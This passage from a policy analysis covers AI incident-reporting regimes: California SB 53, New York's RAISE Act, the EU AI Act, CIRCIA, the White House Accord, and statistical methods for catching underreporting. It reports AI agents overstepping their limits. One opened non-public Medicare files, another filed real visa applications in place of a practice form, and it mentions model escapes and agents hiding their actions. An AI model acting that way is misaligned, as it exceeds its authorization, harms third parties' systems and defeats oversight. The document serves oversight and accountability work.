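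Data on internal models would fill a gap in the current testing agreements. Rosen and Covino point out that these agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release, although companies often use their most advanced models internally first. One such internal model took part in the Hugging Face breach. Rosen and Covino want CAISSI to negotiate access to these models.

Incident data needs a common definition, and the government now has a draft of one. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as an AI agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker. If a malicious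 web page tricks an agent into sending out a hospital's records, the leak isn't a control incident, and officials would lose track of it unless they counted it as misuse.

To turn incident counts into rates, a report also needs totals for the same kind of work. Anthropic's rate of serious cases depended heavily on which records it counted, so a useful report would, for example, count hacking tests with internet access separately from ordinary coding sessions.

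Support for collecting more data extends beyond people who want more regulation. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, rejects what he calls "safetyism" but wants the government to have real-time awareness of AI models' capabilities that matter for national security. He also claims that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best models. He cites no test of this claim, but government break-in exercises could provide one.

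### State and European duties

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents, and a federal rule on cyber incidents is pending.

| Rule | In force | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
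| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
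| US cyber-incident rule (CIRCIA) | Pending | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | CISA |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows how narrow a reporting trigger can be. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm that has already happened: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

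Under California's law, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights if nobody was hurt. California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold either, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. The state therefore gets little warning from the law, because it mostly learns about failures serious enough to make the news anyway.

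An incident report in California must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the number of runs, so officials couldn't calculate a rate from the reports. The state's emergency office must send the legislature a report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). If it lists few incidents or none, that will probably be due more to how the law defines an incident than to the safety of the models.

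California's law does better on internal models. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. That is a fifth of the time California allows. But amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's act into line with California's, and *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article, lists the same four kinds of incident, so New York will receive earlier reports of the same small set of events. The Department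 of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). It could perhaps use that power to ask for total runs, but widening a definition that the legislature wrote would be harder.

The states also differ in how they would learn that a company had kept quiet. New York's final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California protects employees who assess such risks but doesn't require audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028.

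The European definition is the broadest, because it covers serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure without requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that clarify the vague phrase "without undue delay". Companies that follow the code send a first report within two days of learning that a model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach. GovAI complains that European law doesn't then require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons with one another.

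GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. In 2026, these changes could have alerted officials to the warning signs at OpenAI two months before the Hugging Face breach.

### Two federal rules that haven't taken effect

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under the Defense Production Act. It would have covered any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, had a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or planned either within six months. These companies would have notified the department every quarter and then had 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, protections against theft, safety test results, and who held the weights. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

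The six-month look ahead was important. Running at full speed, the smallest covered cluster could train a covered model in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, training would take about a month. A company could therefore start and finish a model between two quarterly reports, and officials would have learned of it in time only by asking about plans.

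The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The rule would have supplied regular data on test results, clusters and protection against theft, but it wasn't designed to collect reports of incidents soon after they happened. The quarterly survey that Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest would use the same law and collect much of the same information.

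The other rule implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022. The rule would cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including health care, energy and information technology (National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026)). CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

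CIRCIA would help measure defenders' losses and could give officials the number of serious attacks that succeed in a year. It could also close part of the gap on stolen weights if it covers AI developers as information-technology companies. But it places the duty to report on the victim. If one company's agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim has to report the attack and may not know where it came from. The agent's developer, which has the logs, would have no duty to report it.

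Congress has not filled that gap. Delo reports that bills on AI incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled there.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

That delay had two parts. OpenAI discovered what its agent had done on some day in August, 44 to 74 days after the event, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. New York's 72-hour deadline, if it had applied, would have cut the second part by 7 to 37 days. California's 15-day deadline would have cut it by at most 25 days, and possibly not at all. Neither would have shortened the first and longer part, because both deadlines start only when the company discovers the event.

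On the known facts, neither state's deadlines would have applied, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. Even if one had applied, the developer would have reported to an American state office, not to the people who run Medicare. A better rule would require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system first.

Until 10 September, Australian officials had no warning from OpenAI that could have led them to close the route the agent had used or check whether other agents had followed it. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. If an agency deletes its detailed access records after 90 days, a warning on day 84 leaves it six days to save them. Other governments lost time too, since an American official who heard about the Medicare files in June would have had a reason to look for agents in federal systems that summer.

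An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form couldn't load it, found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, at least 130 days after the application in May. The harm was trivial, but nobody could have known in advance that the model would do nothing worse.

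### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its main terms, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), commission outside assessments, and set up an independent board committee that receives the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to work to keep their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

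At the 3 December meeting, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

An auditor could check what outsiders now take on trust, such as how many agent runs a company had and whether its monitoring would detect an escape. But under the Accord, the results go to the company's own board. Delo points out that the agreement doesn't require companies to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. A delay like the Medicare one could therefore happen even at a company that kept every promise in the Accord. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

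*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that schemes work less well when they lack any of four things: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The Accord has the beginnings of requirements and verification, but nobody can enforce it, and the government's own testing centre is small. The study is about protecting models from theft, but the same four elements matter for incident reports.

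### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see more than visiting auditors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company can watch how staff use an unreleased model and read logs that the company doesn't share outside. METR thinks outsiders need this kind of access to tell good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour.

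Whether embedded evaluators help the government depends on the terms they work under. They might have to let the company remove information from their reports, as METR had to in its Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to report an escape would mostly inform the company. To inform public decisions, evaluators would need the right to report serious incidents to a named federal office without the company's permission, and some protection against losing access for doing so. They would also have to rotate between companies or be paid from a common fund, since people who depend on one company for years tend to adopt its views.

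### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Its 120-day term, counted from the announcement, ends around 1 February 2027, though its charter allows an extension. Its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommending improvements, some of them under existing government powers (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)).

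The Super Intelligence Force moved quickly at first. On 9 October, a day after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications to the State Department, it declared that developers must report and remedy such incidents as a matter of national security. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

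It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. The October statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The Force also has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Clayton seemed to concede that more was needed when he cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026), which suggests that the government cannot already compel reports.

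The Force was also offering incentives by November. At a meeting on the 12th, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this account in Arabic from an unnamed official whom Bloomberg interviewed. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes the relief as help for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack.

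A hospital that had reasonable defences but was breached by a new kind of attack has a good claim to leniency, and its report would help other hospitals. But blanket relief would also cover a developer whose own agent broke into the hospital, and would weaken that developer's reason to prevent another break-in. Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies at that point, so the final terms may settle who gets relief.

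### The burden on companies

CIRCIA shows how complaints about burden can hold up a rule. Four years after Congress passed the law, companies are still asking for narrower definitions and less overlap with other reporting duties, and the law's main requirements aren't in force. An AI rule could be delayed for the same reasons, particularly if every state sets its own deadline and form.

But an AI rule would apply to perhaps 15 companies, while CIRCIA applies to most larger companies in 16 sectors. Duplication is also fairly easy to avoid. California's emergency office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. CIRCIA also makes exceptions for incidents that a company has reported to certain other agencies.

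The objection applies most strongly to near misses. A developer with ten million agent runs a month and one near miss in every 10,000 runs would have 1,000 to describe each month. Writing those reports would be a lot of work, and nobody in the government would have time to read them. If developers instead reported monthly totals by type and described only the most serious near misses in full, officials would get the rates they need with much less work.

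### Trade secrets and spies

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities because it could hurt them competitively, and incidents because it could damage their reputations. A rival might infer that a launch was close, for example, from a report of how many hacking tests a company ran in March.

California's law already has a workable way to protect confidential information. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the character of what they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests. A federal office could adopt the same rules and publish only combined totals, after a delay of a few months. However, CSET warns that too much secrecy would stop outside researchers from responding to the risks.

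The more serious worry is that a central collection of incident reports would attract spies. They could learn from it which models had escaped, how, and which companies had been slow to notice. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to combine such reports with secret intelligence, which would make them more useful but also more valuable to steal.

The danger of the collection depends on what the government stores. The models themselves are the most valuable target. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a government computing centre that could host model weights for testing, but warns that this would create an unacceptable risk of theft without extremely strong security. Incident reporting doesn't require the government to hold weights. Developers could keep the raw logs, under a legal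 duty to preserve them, and send the government a summary. An investigator who needed more could read the logs at the company. A spy who broke into the government's system would then get a list of failures, many already repaired, instead of the means to repeat them.

### Silence and better detection

Companies may also choose not to report. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters (2025)), and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations (eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine costs it $100,000 on average. A company with billions in revenue might pay that to avoid a scandal just before going public.

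Larger fines would help only if someone other than the developer could discover the incident. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent research, government testers, the breached companies and the developers' own disclosures. Investigators could compare what victims report under CIRCIA with what developers report. CSET wants a secure line for whistleblowers, perhaps with payments to compensate for damage to their careers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests exploring subpoena powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. GovAI would also try a safe harbour for companies that report early and candidly. That could work if a prompt report couldn't be used to fine the company, but the owner of a damaged system could still sue.

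Random audits can catch some silence, though they are weak against rare events. If auditors read *n* randomly chosen logs and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n

If auditors read 3,000 logs and find no problems, the true rate of problems could plausibly still be as high as one in 1,000. They would need about 70,000 clean logs to rule out a rate as high as one in 23,500, the rate Anthropic found in its cyber tests. Auditors should therefore read far more logs from risky work, such as hacking tests with internet access, than from ordinary use.

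Honest reports can mislead as well, because the count rises when monitoring improves. The number of incidents a company reports is roughly

true incidents × share detected

Suppose an AI company has 100 incidents one year and detects 20% of them, so it reports 20. The next year, better controls reduce the true number to 80, but better monitoring detects half of them, so the company reports 40. An official who looked only at the reports would think the danger had doubled and might punish the company even though both its controls and its monitoring had improved.

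A second, separate search can help to estimate the share detected. If the company finds 40 incidents, an outside auditor finds 30 in the same records, and 12 are on both lists, then the company found 12 of the auditor's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, the total is

40 / 0.4 = 100

which is many more than the 58 on the two lists combined. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both the company and the auditor mostly notice the conspicuous incidents, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. It will be furthest off for agents that hide what they did, so auditors should also plant hidden incidents of their own and count how many the company finds.
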